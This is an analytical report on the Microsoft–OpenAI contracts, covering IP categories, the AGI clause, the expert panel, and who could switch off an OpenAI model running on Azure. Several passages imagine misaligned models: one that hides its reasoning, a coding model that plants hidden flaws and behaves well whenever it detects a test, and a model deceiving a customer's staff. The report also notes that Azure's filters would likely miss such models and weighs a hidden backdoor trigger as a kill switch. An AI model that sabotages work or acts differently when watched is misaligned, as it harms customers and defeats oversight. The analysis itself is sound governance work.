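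Nadella's broadest statement was about chips. OpenAI has a program to design its own, and when Dylan Patel asked how much access Microsoft had to it, Nadella answered, "All of it." Patel asked whether consumer hardware was the only IP that Microsoft didn't have, and Nadella said, "That's it." The first answer concerns data center hardware, and Microsoft does keep its rights to that IP under the October terms. The second is accurate only if one ignores time limits, because Microsoft's rights to research IP will expire before its other rights.

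Two days after the April 2026 amendment, Nadella told analysts on Microsoft's earnings call that the company had "a frontier model, royalty free, with all the IP rights" until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it" (Microsoft, 2026). The model is royalty-free because Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. Hood said that IP from partnerships was free to Microsoft "for a long time" and that using it helped profit margins. Nadella also said Microsoft had recently used OpenAI's IP in Copilot's multi-step search of a company's information and in a change to the Researcher agent that adapts its reasoning to the complexity of a request.

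The basic claim that Microsoft has broad rights until 2032 is solid, because American securities law punishes materially false statements to investors, even if executives like to sound confident on earnings calls. But OpenAI may or may not be able to withdraw some of those rights. A contract can grant "all the IP rights" and also set out when they end, and no analyst on the call asked about such terms.

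In their joint statement of February 2026, the companies used slightly different wording, saying that Microsoft had a "license and access" to IP across OpenAI's models and products. The word "access" suggests that OpenAI must make the material available to Microsoft as well as permit its use. The statement doesn't specify by when or in what form, and the companies had already argued about both.

### Disputes over what OpenAI had to hand over

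Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, became a source of tension after he joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI unit. By June he was examining the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4, according to Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024). People at both companies told Semafor that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's products only after their official launch and had no rights to its experimental research. In practice, Microsoft often saw products long before launch because its engineers helped run them at scale. Semafor's reporter suggested that OpenAI could withhold its most advanced research if relations worsened.

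Relations cooled that autumn after OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a chain of thought (a series of intermediate reasoning steps) before it answers. On a video call with leaders of both companies, Suleyman asked OpenAI's staff to explain how o1 worked. One person on the call and two Microsoft employees told The Information for *Microsoft’s AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI* that he was annoyed that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation of how it had programmed the model to reason. Beebom's *Microsoft AI Chief Apparently Yelled at OpenAI Employees; Cracks Starting to Appear?* summarises a New York Times report of what seems to be the same call. According to that report, Suleyman yelled at an OpenAI employee because he thought new technology was arriving too slowly.

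Neither account suggests that OpenAI kept o1 itself from Microsoft. The quarrel was over how OpenAI had made it, knowledge that the companies would class as research IP a year later. That knowledge would matter a great deal in a dispute about misalignment. If OpenAI warned that its training had taught a model to conceal its real reasoning, Microsoft would want to see the details of that training before it gave up a profitable product, and OpenAI had been reluctant to share such details. Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* relays a report that Microsoft also had trouble using what it did receive.

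A bigger dispute concerned Windsurf, an AI code editor startup that OpenAI planned in May 2025 to buy for $3 billion. According to Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025), the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology, including any that OpenAI acquired, unless the companies negotiated an exception. Windsurf's executives did not want to share information about their product with Microsoft, so OpenAI asked for an exception.

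Microsoft had already granted an exception for io, designer Jony Ive's hardware startup, because it had no plans to make AI devices for consumers. Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal* recounts that Microsoft refused one for Windsurf, which competes with GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's own code editor. In July OpenAI confirmed to Fortune (2025) that its exclusive period to buy Windsurf had expired, and Windsurf's founders left for Google DeepMind with some of their staff.

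The October terms exclude consumer hardware, which looks like a general version of the io exception. Windsurf is more telling, because Microsoft insisted on its contractual rights even though OpenAI stood to lose a $3 billion acquisition. But Microsoft had a commercial reason to insist, and it might be more flexible about a model that OpenAI could show to be dangerous.

Axios and Semafor also disagree about whether the older contract covered all of OpenAI's technology, as Axios reports, or only launched products. The October summary fits Axios's account better, because it says Microsoft's research rights "will remain" until AGI or 2030, so Microsoft must have had some already. Semafor's sources may have been describing what OpenAI shared in practice.

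### A model that OpenAI keeps to itself

Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's research IP until AGI is verified or until 2030. OpenAI names models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP. Going by the published wording, Microsoft therefore has some sort of right to a model that OpenAI uses only for internal research because it considers the model too risky to sell.

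It is much less clear what that right allows. The summary includes internal models in research IP but excludes model weights, without explaining where an internal model's weights belong. The list of exclusions begins with "Beyond that", which suggests that the exclusions don't apply to the internal models just mentioned. On this reading, an internal model's weights are research IP, and Microsoft loses its rights to them by 2030. If weights were never research IP, Microsoft could claim an internal model's weights through 2032, and there would have been little point in naming internal models as an example. Even a clear right to research IP might only let Microsoft study a model, not sell it on Azure.

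The word "intended" could also cause a dispute. OpenAI trains most of its large models to sell them. If it found a serious flaw in the last weeks of testing and shelved the model, it could say that it now intended the model for research only. Microsoft could reply that OpenAI had built a commercial model and was bound to share it. The published terms don't specify when intention is judged or set a deadline for delivery. OpenAI would have the practical advantage unless the files were already on Microsoft's machines, because Microsoft would have to bargain or sue for a model that OpenAI had called unsafe.

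### A model already on Azure, and its repaired version

Once OpenAI has delivered a model, the published wording favours Microsoft. A GPT model on sale in Foundry is plainly a model, its weights are not research IP, and the license runs through 2032. Neither company has published anything that limits the license to models OpenAI still sells or still considers safe.

OpenAI might try to reclassify the model as research-only, though that would be an odd description of a model both companies had been selling to the public. Reclassifying it would also achieve little before 2030 unless the panel verified AGI, because Microsoft has rights to research IP as well. OpenAI would have a better basis in a separate clause on safety, suspension or legal compliance that overrides the grant, if the full contract has one.

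OpenAI might instead repair the model by training it further and then send Microsoft the new weights. The license presumably covers the repaired version, since it is also an OpenAI model, but no published term requires Microsoft to install it or switch off the old one. Microsoft would usually want the repair, though further training can make a model slower or more likely to refuse harmless requests. If Microsoft thought OpenAI had exaggerated the flaw, it might decide that the original served customers better.

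The repair method and the repaired weights could also fall into different categories. A confidential technique for removing deceptive behaviour would be research IP, so from 2031 Microsoft could receive a corrected model without any right to learn how OpenAI had corrected it. Microsoft could not then apply the same correction to versions it had modified itself, and would have to rebuild them from the corrected model. However, it is unclear how much of a repair would count as research IP, because a repair might consist largely of fine-tuning, and Microsoft keeps its rights to fine-tuning code for the longer term.

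### Fine-tuned copies

Azure customers have fine-tuned many OpenAI models on their own data, but the published license terms do not mention customers. Microsoft offers fine-tuning openly and has rights to the fine-tuning code, so it must have permission to provide the service. A fine-tuned copy consists mostly of OpenAI's weights, or depends on them to run, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that its rights in the base model extend to the copy. But this would give OpenAI no more power over the copy than it has over the base model. If Microsoft is allowed to keep running a base model against OpenAI's wishes, it can presumably keep running customers' fine-tuned versions too.

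The public terms don't settle whether the customers could keep using their copies for a time if OpenAI managed to end Microsoft's rights to a base model, or who would compensate them if they couldn't. Their contracts are with Microsoft, not OpenAI, and they may have paid for the training and built a service on the result.

Microsoft's own modified versions could be even more contentious. After further training on Microsoft's data, a model like the one in Excel Agent might no longer behave like OpenAI's original. Microsoft could argue that its training had removed the problem, and it would have test results for that version that OpenAI lacked. OpenAI could answer that a deep flaw may survive later training. Neither the license categories nor the guardrails phrase provides a way to settle this dispute.

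### Models that Microsoft trains itself

Microsoft could also pass on a flaw by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. In an interview with Nadella, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Microsoft theoretically had the right to distill OpenAI's models or to "fork" its code, which means copying the code and developing the copy separately. Nadella neither confirmed nor disputed this. He talked about using GPT models in Microsoft's products and said he didn't want to spend computing power duplicating them. Patel's suggestion is therefore weak evidence of what the contract allows.

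The October terms offer better evidence. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI, its models are "subject to compute thresholds", which are limits based on the computing used in training. The companies would have little reason to limit such use if the contract banned it, so Microsoft can apparently use OpenAI's IP to build its own models up to some scale.

In October 2025, OpenAI described the thresholds as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today", but gave no figures. "Size of systems" might refer to the number of chips or the total amount of computation. The public terms don't specify whether the thresholds rise over time or what happens if Microsoft crosses one. Since the thresholds concern attempts to develop AGI, a small model for writing spreadsheet formulas is probably exempt. The April 2026 announcement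 doesn't mention the thresholds.

They may be what remains of a tighter restriction. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that when Suleyman arrived in 2024, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI put clear limits on what he could do. Nadella said in his November interview that the new agreement let Microsoft be open about building a "superintelligence team".

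The thresholds restrict the scale of Microsoft's models, not their behaviour. A small Microsoft model could learn bad behaviour from a misaligned GPT model while staying far below any threshold. It would have its own weights, so it would keep running even if the GPT model were removed from every server. To stop it, OpenAI would have to argue that the new model made improper use of its IP, and the published terms don't settle whether a model's outputs count as OpenAI's IP.

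Microsoft (2026) told investors on its July 29 earnings call that it had announced more than a dozen of its own MAI models, including its first reasoning model, and that one of them matched GPT-5.6 in quality on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. This doesn't show that Microsoft trained any of them on GPT outputs. Nadella also said that Microsoft's products now keep their tools and memory separate from any one model family, so that "every model is substitutable". If that holds for harder tasks too, Microsoft would lose less by giving up a disputed GPT model, and might not think its rights to that model were worth fighting for.

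## The AGI clause as a way out of the license

Between 2019 and 2025, OpenAI could have cut Microsoft's rights short by declaring that it had built AGI. The 2019 deal licensed only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. This became known as the AGI clause. It is the only known term that let OpenAI end part of the license on its own, so it is the obvious place to look for a power to withdraw a model.

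### What the clause was for

OpenAI wanted to sell its early technology to pay for developing AGI, without selling AGI itself. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the point of licensing was to fund that work. When Musk complained about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation in October 2022, Altman replied that OpenAI had needed a lot of capital while keeping a way to "give the AGI to humanity". As early as August 2018, OpenAI had warned potential investors that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits.

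These statements are all about who would own AGI and benefit from it. None of them suggests that OpenAI meant the clause as protection against a model that behaved badly.

Brockman also told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". If the contract matched his description, this option was a better safety tool than the AGI clause. OpenAI could have declined to license a finished model if it found something wrong with it, whether or not the model was near AGI. The option seems to have disappeared by 2023, when Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's technology, according to Axios. It also would not have helped with models that OpenAI had already licensed.

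OpenAI's founders had once discussed a rule based on danger. In November 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that the planned laboratory's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". A month earlier he had proposed a separate safety board, which he called the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Either rule could have applied to a harmful model well short of AGI. But both were proposals in emails written years before the Microsoft deal, and they covered releasing a technology, not recalling it.

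### Who would decide, and by what definition

The Verge's report on the 2019 contract gives its definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", but not the procedure for applying it. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained* quotes OpenAI's website on the procedure: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." OpenAI added that such a system was excluded from its IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft. This was a public summary, and the contract may have added conditions, such as a notice period or a way for Microsoft to object.

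The definition left so much to the board's judgment that two honest boards could have disagreed about whether the same model was AGI. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations or most of what employers pay for, and it might or might not include physical work such as nursing and plumbing. "Outperforms humans" could mean outperforming a typical worker or the best specialist. When OpenAI announced the Microsoft deal, it described AGI differently, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. A model might meet that description without being able to do physical work.

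To use its power in time, the board also had to know what the company was building. Board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley learned from screenshots on social media that ChatGPT had launched, according to depositions that GeekWire reviewed. Altman says that ChatGPT used existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Even so, directors who found out about major releases afterwards would have struggled to declare a model AGI before Microsoft was selling it.

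Microsoft had no vote on whether AGI had arrived, but it had some influence over who would sit on the board that decided. While OpenAI's leaders were negotiating Altman's return in November 2023, Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, texted Altman their opinions of possible new directors. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". GeekWire likens this to a shadow veto.

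### The $100 billion test

The companies reportedly added a financial test for AGI in their 2023 agreement. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The Information reported this in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison quotes the report via TechCrunch.

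The $100 billion figure was enormous for OpenAI at the time. In 2022 people at the company most often cited a goal of $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. The figure came from the limits OpenAI had placed on its investors' returns. Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, had said in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining". By tying AGI to those limits, the companies made it very unlikely that Microsoft would lose its rights before OpenAI could pay its early investors in full.

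The test required the ability to generate profits, so the board might have been able to rely on a forecast instead of waiting for the profits themselves. It is unclear whether the test replaced the 2019 definition or added a second condition, but either way it made the clause harder to use. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was, if anything, more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

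A profit test is particularly unsuitable for withdrawing a dangerous model. OpenAI would have had to argue both that the model could make very large profits and that nobody should sell it. Microsoft could have replied that a model too dangerous to sell would make no profit and therefore fail the test.

### A dangerous model short of AGI

Suppose that in 2024 OpenAI had discovered that a coding model on Azure sometimes put hidden flaws into customers' software but behaved well whenever it detected a test. This misaligned model could have done serious damage, but the clause would not have applied, because a model that only writes software does not outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The clause would have excluded a system that did outperform humans at most such work from the license, even if it was well-behaved.

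The clause depended on a system's capabilities, whereas misalignment is about how a system tends to use them. A misaligned AGI, the kind of system many safety researchers worry about most, would have met the definition. The clause could have been useful in that case, although OpenAI would have had to prove that the model was capable enough, not that it was dangerous.

Before October 2025, the board might have tried to stretch the definition of AGI to cover a lesser model, since no outside panel would have checked its decision. That would have been a drastic way to withdraw one faulty product. OpenAI would have had to announce publicly that it had built AGI, and Microsoft would probably have sued. A court would then have judged the model against a definition it plainly didn't meet.

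It is also unclear whether the clause applied to models Microsoft already had. Willison writes that AGI would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void", which suggests that Microsoft would have lost everything. GeekWire's trial coverage describes only a loss of access to future models. OpenAI's website said the license excluded "such a system", meaning the AGI itself. Under that wording, a declaration would not have affected Microsoft's rights to GPT-4.

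OpenAI's wording is probably the best guide of the three, because OpenAI stood to gain from a broad exclusion and had little reason to describe its own rights too narrowly. The clause could still have affected a model already on Azure in one case. If OpenAI's board had decided after delivery that the model was AGI, Microsoft's license to it would presumably have lapsed. Microsoft would then have had no right to run the model, though it would still have had any copy OpenAI had given it.

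### Bargaining power and the fear of an early declaration

The AGI clause could have influenced Microsoft even if it was unlikely ever to apply. If OpenAI had asked Microsoft in 2024 to take a dangerous model off Azure, Microsoft would have had to weigh the revenue from that model against the risk of losing every better model that came later. Even a small chance of an AGI declaration might have made cooperation the better choice.

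The threat, however, would have been believable only if OpenAI's models were plausibly close to AGI and OpenAI was prepared to fight its largest investor, which also supplied most of its computing. Carrying it out would have ended much of the partnership, so OpenAI might reasonably have saved the threat for something more important to it than a single model.

Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. By 2025 Microsoft had built Copilot and other products on OpenAI's models, so it had much more to lose.

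OpenAI also had a financial reason to declare AGI early. It was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and the payments were due to stop when AGI arrived. The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would decide when that had happened. Whatever the directors' motives, Microsoft would have found it hard to trust a declaration that saved OpenAI billions of dollars. The $100 billion test reduced the risk of an early declaration but left room for argument about how much a system could earn, so Microsoft still had an obvious reason to ask for an outside check.

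Microsoft was in a good position to negotiate because OpenAI needed its approval for the 2025 restructuring. The companies have not said exactly what they traded for what. But when the deal closed, OpenAI had its new corporate structure, and Microsoft no longer risked losing access to OpenAI's models if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI had apparently used its bargaining power to gain commercial freedom, and the published terms gave it no right to recall an unsafe model in return.

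### The expert panel

Under the October 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI could no longer make the decision alone, as TechRadar noted. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, how long they would have or what evidence they would need. Under the published wording, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so Microsoft apparently could not ask it to examine a model. The panel was to verify capability, and nothing published gave it authority to rule on a model's safety.

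The extension of Microsoft's license to post-AGI models affected OpenAI's power to withdraw a model more than the panel did. Before October 2025, a misaligned AGI would have fallen outside the license. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new terms Microsoft would keep its rights to such a model even after the panel verified it as AGI, subject to undefined "safety guardrails". The AGI clause therefore stopped being a way to take models away from Microsoft six months before commentators declared it dead.

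If the panel had verified a declaration of AGI, Microsoft would still have lost its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to research IP. OpenAI could have used the prospect of those losses to pressure Microsoft in a dispute over safety, but only if it could persuade the panel that AGI had arrived.

The definition the panel would have used is uncertain. The reported $100 billion test had depended on limits on investors' profits, which the restructuring removed. The October announcement did not define AGI. In their joint statement of February 27, 2026, quoted by Willison, the companies said that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", referring to the definition in the contract. A contractual definition therefore still existed, but it could have been the sentence from 2019, a version of the profit test or something the companies had never published.

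### What is left of the clause

The five published terms of the April 2026 amendment do not mention AGI. The closest they come is OpenAI's description of its payments to Microsoft as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Most commentators concluded that the clause was gone. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, took the wording on payments to mean that the "until AGI" condition had ended. Willison agreed, but added "as far as I can tell". Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, went further, writing that there was no longer an independent panel or any condition tied to a declaration of AGI. Her article bases this on the wording on payments and quotes neither company as saying the panel had been abolished.

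The commentators are right about the money and the exclusivity. The other effects of AGI are harder to settle, as a comparison of the two sets of published terms shows:

| What AGI would have affected under the October 2025 terms | Position after April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive license to models and products | The license is non-exclusive, so AGI makes no difference |
| Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | Ended |
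| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Continue through 2030 up to a cap, regardless of technical progress |
| Microsoft's rights to research IP | Not mentioned |
| Limits on the computing Microsoft may use to build AGI with OpenAI's IP | Not mentioned |

The phrase about technical progress applies only to payments. If October's terms on research IP carried over into the amended agreement, verified AGI would still end those rights early, and the clause and the panel would both survive for that purpose. Against this, OpenAI said the amendment would "simplify" the partnership, and keeping an expert panel to decide when one category of rights ends would do little to simplify it, especially as those rights expire in 2030 anyway. But the companies could easily have announced the end of the clause, and they didn't. Field's conclusion may well be correct, but for research IP it remains an inference.

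If the clause survives there, OpenAI has less reason to abuse it than it had in 2025. Declaring AGI would no longer end OpenAI's payments or free it from exclusivity, so a declaration might be easier to believe. After a declaration, Microsoft could lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential methods a few years early, and perhaps its rights to models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it would keep its license to the models it sells on Azure.

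That could even make a dispute over a misaligned model harder to settle, because Microsoft could keep running the model but would have no right to the training details that might convince it the model is flawed.

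## Who holds the weights and who can switch a model off

The legal right to stop the use of a model and the practical ability to stop it can belong to different companies. When OpenAI runs a model itself, it can refuse any customer's requests at any moment, even if its contract with that customer forbids it. On Azure, the position seems to be the reverse. OpenAI may have a right to end Microsoft's use of a model, depending on the license and the law, but Microsoft runs the machines. If a court ordered Microsoft to stop running an OpenAI model there, Microsoft would still have to shut it down itself.

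### A request to an OpenAI model on Azure

Imagine a German insurance company that uses GPT-6.2 Astra in Foundry to summarise claims. Microsoft explains what happens to such a request in its data-privacy documentation for "Azure Direct Models", a group of models that it hosts itself and that includes OpenAI's:

1. The insurer's software sends the text of a claim to Microsoft's API. If the insurer has chosen the EU data zone, Microsoft may process the text in any EU country. On the global service it may do so anywhere it has deployed the model.
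2. Microsoft's filters check the text for harmful content as it arrives.
3. The model runs in Microsoft's Azure environment and generates a summary. It keeps no record of the text or the summary.
4. The filters check the summary too, and can block it if it exceeds the thresholds set for that deployment.
5. Separate software looks for signs that the insurer is breaking Microsoft's rules of use. If it finds any, Microsoft may pick out a sample of requests and answers for review, normally by other AI models and sometimes by authorised Microsoft employees. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees work there too.

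Microsoft tells customers that their requests and answers are not available to OpenAI, and that the models on Azure do not interact with ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. In a post on how it secures AI models, Microsoft adds that it hosts the whole service on its own servers, with "no runtime connections to the model providers", which means that a model on Azure does not contact OpenAI while it is running.

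Microsoft is describing its own service in these documents, but banks and hospitals rely on them when they decide where to send confidential data, so a false description could be very expensive for Microsoft. The security post is undated but probably comes from early 2025, since it presents the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as new. Microsoft was still publishing the privacy documentation in May 2026, after the latest amendment to its agreement with OpenAI.

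For the service to work this way, Microsoft must have the complete weights of every OpenAI model it sells. It probably runs many copies of the popular ones, because one set of chips can handle only a limited number of requests at once. Those copies are probably in more than one place, since Microsoft sells GPT-6.2 Astra across many regions.

The documentation covers Foundry but not Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, which may handle data differently. It also doesn't cover everything in Foundry's catalogue. Microsoft lists Anthropic's Claude models separately, as models from partners, and Anthropic apparently runs those itself. If so, Anthropic could cut off Claude in Foundry by refusing requests, while OpenAI could not do the same with GPT, even though customers choose both from the same catalogue.

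### Who would notice a misaligned model

Because Microsoft promises not to share customers' data with OpenAI, OpenAI cannot see how its models behave on Azure. If GPT-6.2 Astra began deceiving the insurer's staff, OpenAI would have to learn of it from its own tests, from conversations on ChatGPT or its API, or from a customer who complained.

Microsoft is better placed, but it designed its abuse monitoring to catch customers who misuse a model, for example by repeatedly asking for help with malware. Its filters look for recognisable kinds of harmful content. Both systems would probably not flag a model that quietly put security flaws into a customer's software, because the request would be innocent and the answer would look like ordinary code.

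Some large customers also have permission to modify the abuse monitoring. Microsoft then does not store their requests for human review, though automated checks may continue. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful responses but logs only whether each model may be deployed. A researcher could later learn almost nothing from that log about whether a flaw had survived fine-tuning.

In a dispute, OpenAI would probably rely on evidence from outside Azure. Microsoft could object that its customers use the model for different tasks and with different filters, and OpenAI would have no records to rebut this. The best evidence might come from Microsoft's customers. Some Foundry features store their message history, and Microsoft's promise doesn't prevent customers from showing it to OpenAI.

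### Could OpenAI have a remote switch?

Microsoft's privacy documentation and security post mention no technical mechanism that would let OpenAI disable a model on Azure. There are at least three ways to build one, but each is unlikely given what is public about the service.

The simplest way for OpenAI to switch off a model would be for the software that runs it to check regularly with OpenAI's servers that it is still authorized, as some commercial software does, and to stop if it is not. This would require a connection to OpenAI while the model is running, and Microsoft says there is no such connection.

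OpenAI could instead deliver encrypted weights and release the key only to approved machines. It could then withhold the key the next time a server restarted, without needing a permanent connection. But Microsoft plans to train GPT models further on its own data, and its engineers would find that very hard with weights they could not freely open.

The most unusual method would be to hide a trigger in the weights. OpenAI could in principle train a model to refuse all requests after it saw a secret phrase. Microsoft says it scans its highest-visibility models for backdoors and signs of tampering before release, but concedes that no scan can detect everything. A hidden trigger would also sabotage a product that OpenAI's largest commercial partner sells to banks, and OpenAI would need someone to send the phrase to every copy.

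The available evidence suggests that OpenAI would have to ask Microsoft to switch off a model that Microsoft runs. The companies could have agreed to let OpenAI do this itself without the public knowing, since Microsoft would have little reason to advertise to business customers that another company could turn off their software. Microsoft could physically disrupt OpenAI more easily than the reverse, because OpenAI runs some of its own services on rented Azure machines, though doing so in a dispute would presumably breach the contract.

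### How Microsoft turns a model off

Microsoft can itself switch a model off. Once it retires a model, every request to that model returns the error "410 Gone", a standard web code for something permanently removed. Microsoft normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a finished product and 30 days' notice for a preview.

Microsoft can also replace one model with another. On March 31, 2026, it moved customers on its regional "Standard" service from two older versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, without the customers having to do anything. The service had not previously offered GPT-5.1, so Microsoft added it in all eight regions where the old versions had been running. If Microsoft agreed that a model was misaligned, it could presumably use the same process to move much of its business to a safer one.

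Microsoft keeps the weights of a generally available model unchanged so customers can rely on consistent behaviour. If OpenAI sent corrected weights, Microsoft would have to release them as a new version under this policy, and the flawed version would keep running beside it. Customers on the Standard service can choose to upgrade when Microsoft names a new default version, wait until the old one retires, or never upgrade automatically. Customers with reserved capacity always have to upgrade manually. Microsoft would therefore have to retire the flawed version to move everyone off it.

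Microsoft reserves the right to order emergency retirements of models. It sets no minimum notice for them and refers customers to the Azure terms of service. Its stated grounds do not include a request from the model's developer, so OpenAI would have to persuade Microsoft that its finding amounted to a security or compliance issue.

In ordinary circumstances, the two companies can withdraw the same model months apart. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but let business and education customers keep using it inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT they had set up for particular tasks) until April 3. Microsoft planned to serve the model until October 1, about six months after its last day in ChatGPT. OpenAI was still selling GPT-4o through its own API, however, so the nine-month gap for codex-mini is a clearer example.

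Fine-tuned copies can stay in use long after sales of the base model end. Both companies planned to stop selling GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, in October 2026, but Microsoft's June schedule lets customers run their fine-tuned versions until October 14, 2027. It also lets existing customers train new versions until at least April 14, 2027. That training requires the base model, so Microsoft must keep a copy of its weights for nearly six months after both companies have stopped selling it.

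If OpenAI discovered a serious flaw in GPT-4.1 nano today, it would have no product of its own left to withdraw, but Microsoft's customers could still be running fine-tuned versions of the flawed model. Those customers can delete their versions at any time, and Microsoft can stop serving those versions. OpenAI apparently can do neither. It may not know how many fine-tuned versions exist, because Microsoft makes each one available only to the customer who created it.

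### November 2023

Microsoft once had to consider seriously how it would manage without OpenAI. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. According to GeekWire, Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

Nadella said publicly that Microsoft would cope. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO says "It wouldn't matter if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow"* quotes him as saying, "We have the data, IP rights, and all the capability." The quotation comes from a headline and may be condensed. He was also trying to reassure customers and shareholders during a crisis, so he had good reason to sound confident.

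Nadella was talking about OpenAI disappearing, and he claimed that Microsoft had both the legal right to use the technology and the practical means to do so. The way Azure works supports the practical part of his claim, because a company that hosts the weights on its own servers, with no connection to the developer, can keep a finished model running if the developer closes. If OpenAI still existed and objected to a model, Microsoft would have the same weights and machines, but OpenAI could warn Microsoft's customers about the model's dangers and go to court to enforce the license. OpenAI would also know the model better than Microsoft did.

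The court documents show that Microsoft's private planning was about people. On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith's team had done the legal work for the new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (RAI stood for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and was ready to file the papers as soon as the Washington state office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then put money into the company and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

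Nadella later testified that hiring Altman and his team was "definitely not my preferred thing". Most of the estimated $25 billion cost would have gone towards matching the pay and shares that OpenAI's staff stood to lose. Microsoft already had OpenAI's existing models on its servers and would have been paying for future ones, so the large sum does not necessarily contradict the claim that OpenAI's disappearance wouldn't matter.

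The plans GeekWire describes do not cover how Microsoft would have kept GPT-4 running. Perhaps Microsoft's executives thought that was already settled, since Azure customers were using the model on Microsoft's own servers throughout. But Musk's lawyers chose these exhibits, and they had little reason to include an engineer's memo about keeping a service online. The documents are consistent with Nadella's claim but do not prove it.

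Nadella's claim is strongest for models that Microsoft already has, and a dispute over a misaligned model would be about one of those. Microsoft could keep selling the model without help from OpenAI's researchers, but it might well need their help to understand what was wrong with it. OpenAI could refuse that help until Microsoft took the model down.

### Cutting off Cursor

OpenAI can cut off a customer that has no copy of the weights, as it did with Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI models built in. Cursor had bought access to OpenAI's models for nearly four years. OpenAI withdrew them after Musk's company SpaceX acquired Cursor for $60 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*.

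On August 28 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to wind down the contract, and proposed to end access on November 12. It would not give Cursor any new models in the meantime, including the forthcoming Astra. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk's takeover, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had broken OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX.

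Cursor's requests went to OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI was technically able to refuse them immediately, but its contract with Cursor held it back. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI chose to give the longest notice the contract provided, about eleven weeks, so that developers had time to adjust. If Cursor had stayed independent, OpenAI would not have had this particular right to cancel, though it would still have had the technical ability to cut Cursor off.

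It is unclear whether access ended on November 12 as planned. In its guidance for Cursor's users, OpenAI said that Cursor might choose to stop sooner and that OpenAI would announce the official date once both companies had confirmed it.

The same guidance told developers how to keep using OpenAI's models inside Cursor. They could pay OpenAI directly and enter their own API key (a code that identifies the paying customer), install OpenAI's coding assistant Codex as an extension, or connect through an account with a provider such as Azure or Amazon Bedrock. Developers' own keys and outside accounts work only for chat and agent features on their computers, not for features in which Cursor supplies or selects the model, such as its autocomplete and cloud agents.

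In late November, after the proposed cutoff, Cursor's *Bring your own API key* still listed both OpenAI and Azure OpenAI as supported providers. Cursor also explained there that every request passes through its servers, which assemble the final prompt, even when the developer supplies the key. OpenAI's cutoff was therefore to end only Cursor's own purchases. Cursor, a SpaceX company, could still handle traffic to OpenAI's models for users who paid for it themselves.

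Cursor itself might be able to buy the models from Microsoft and supply them to all its users, but neither company's guidance addresses this. OpenAI could not block such a purchase by refusing requests, since they would go to Azure. It would need Microsoft's agreement or a term in their contract that restricts who may buy. Microsoft is apparently willing to do business with Musk's companies, because it sells xAI's Grok models in Foundry, but it might not be eager to help Cursor, which competes with GitHub Copilot.

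The episode shows that ending one customer's contract leaves the model available elsewhere. It does not show Microsoft defying OpenAI, because OpenAI itself recommended the Azure route to individual developers. If OpenAI had been worried about the model rather than SpaceX, sending developers to Azure would have undermined its own aim.

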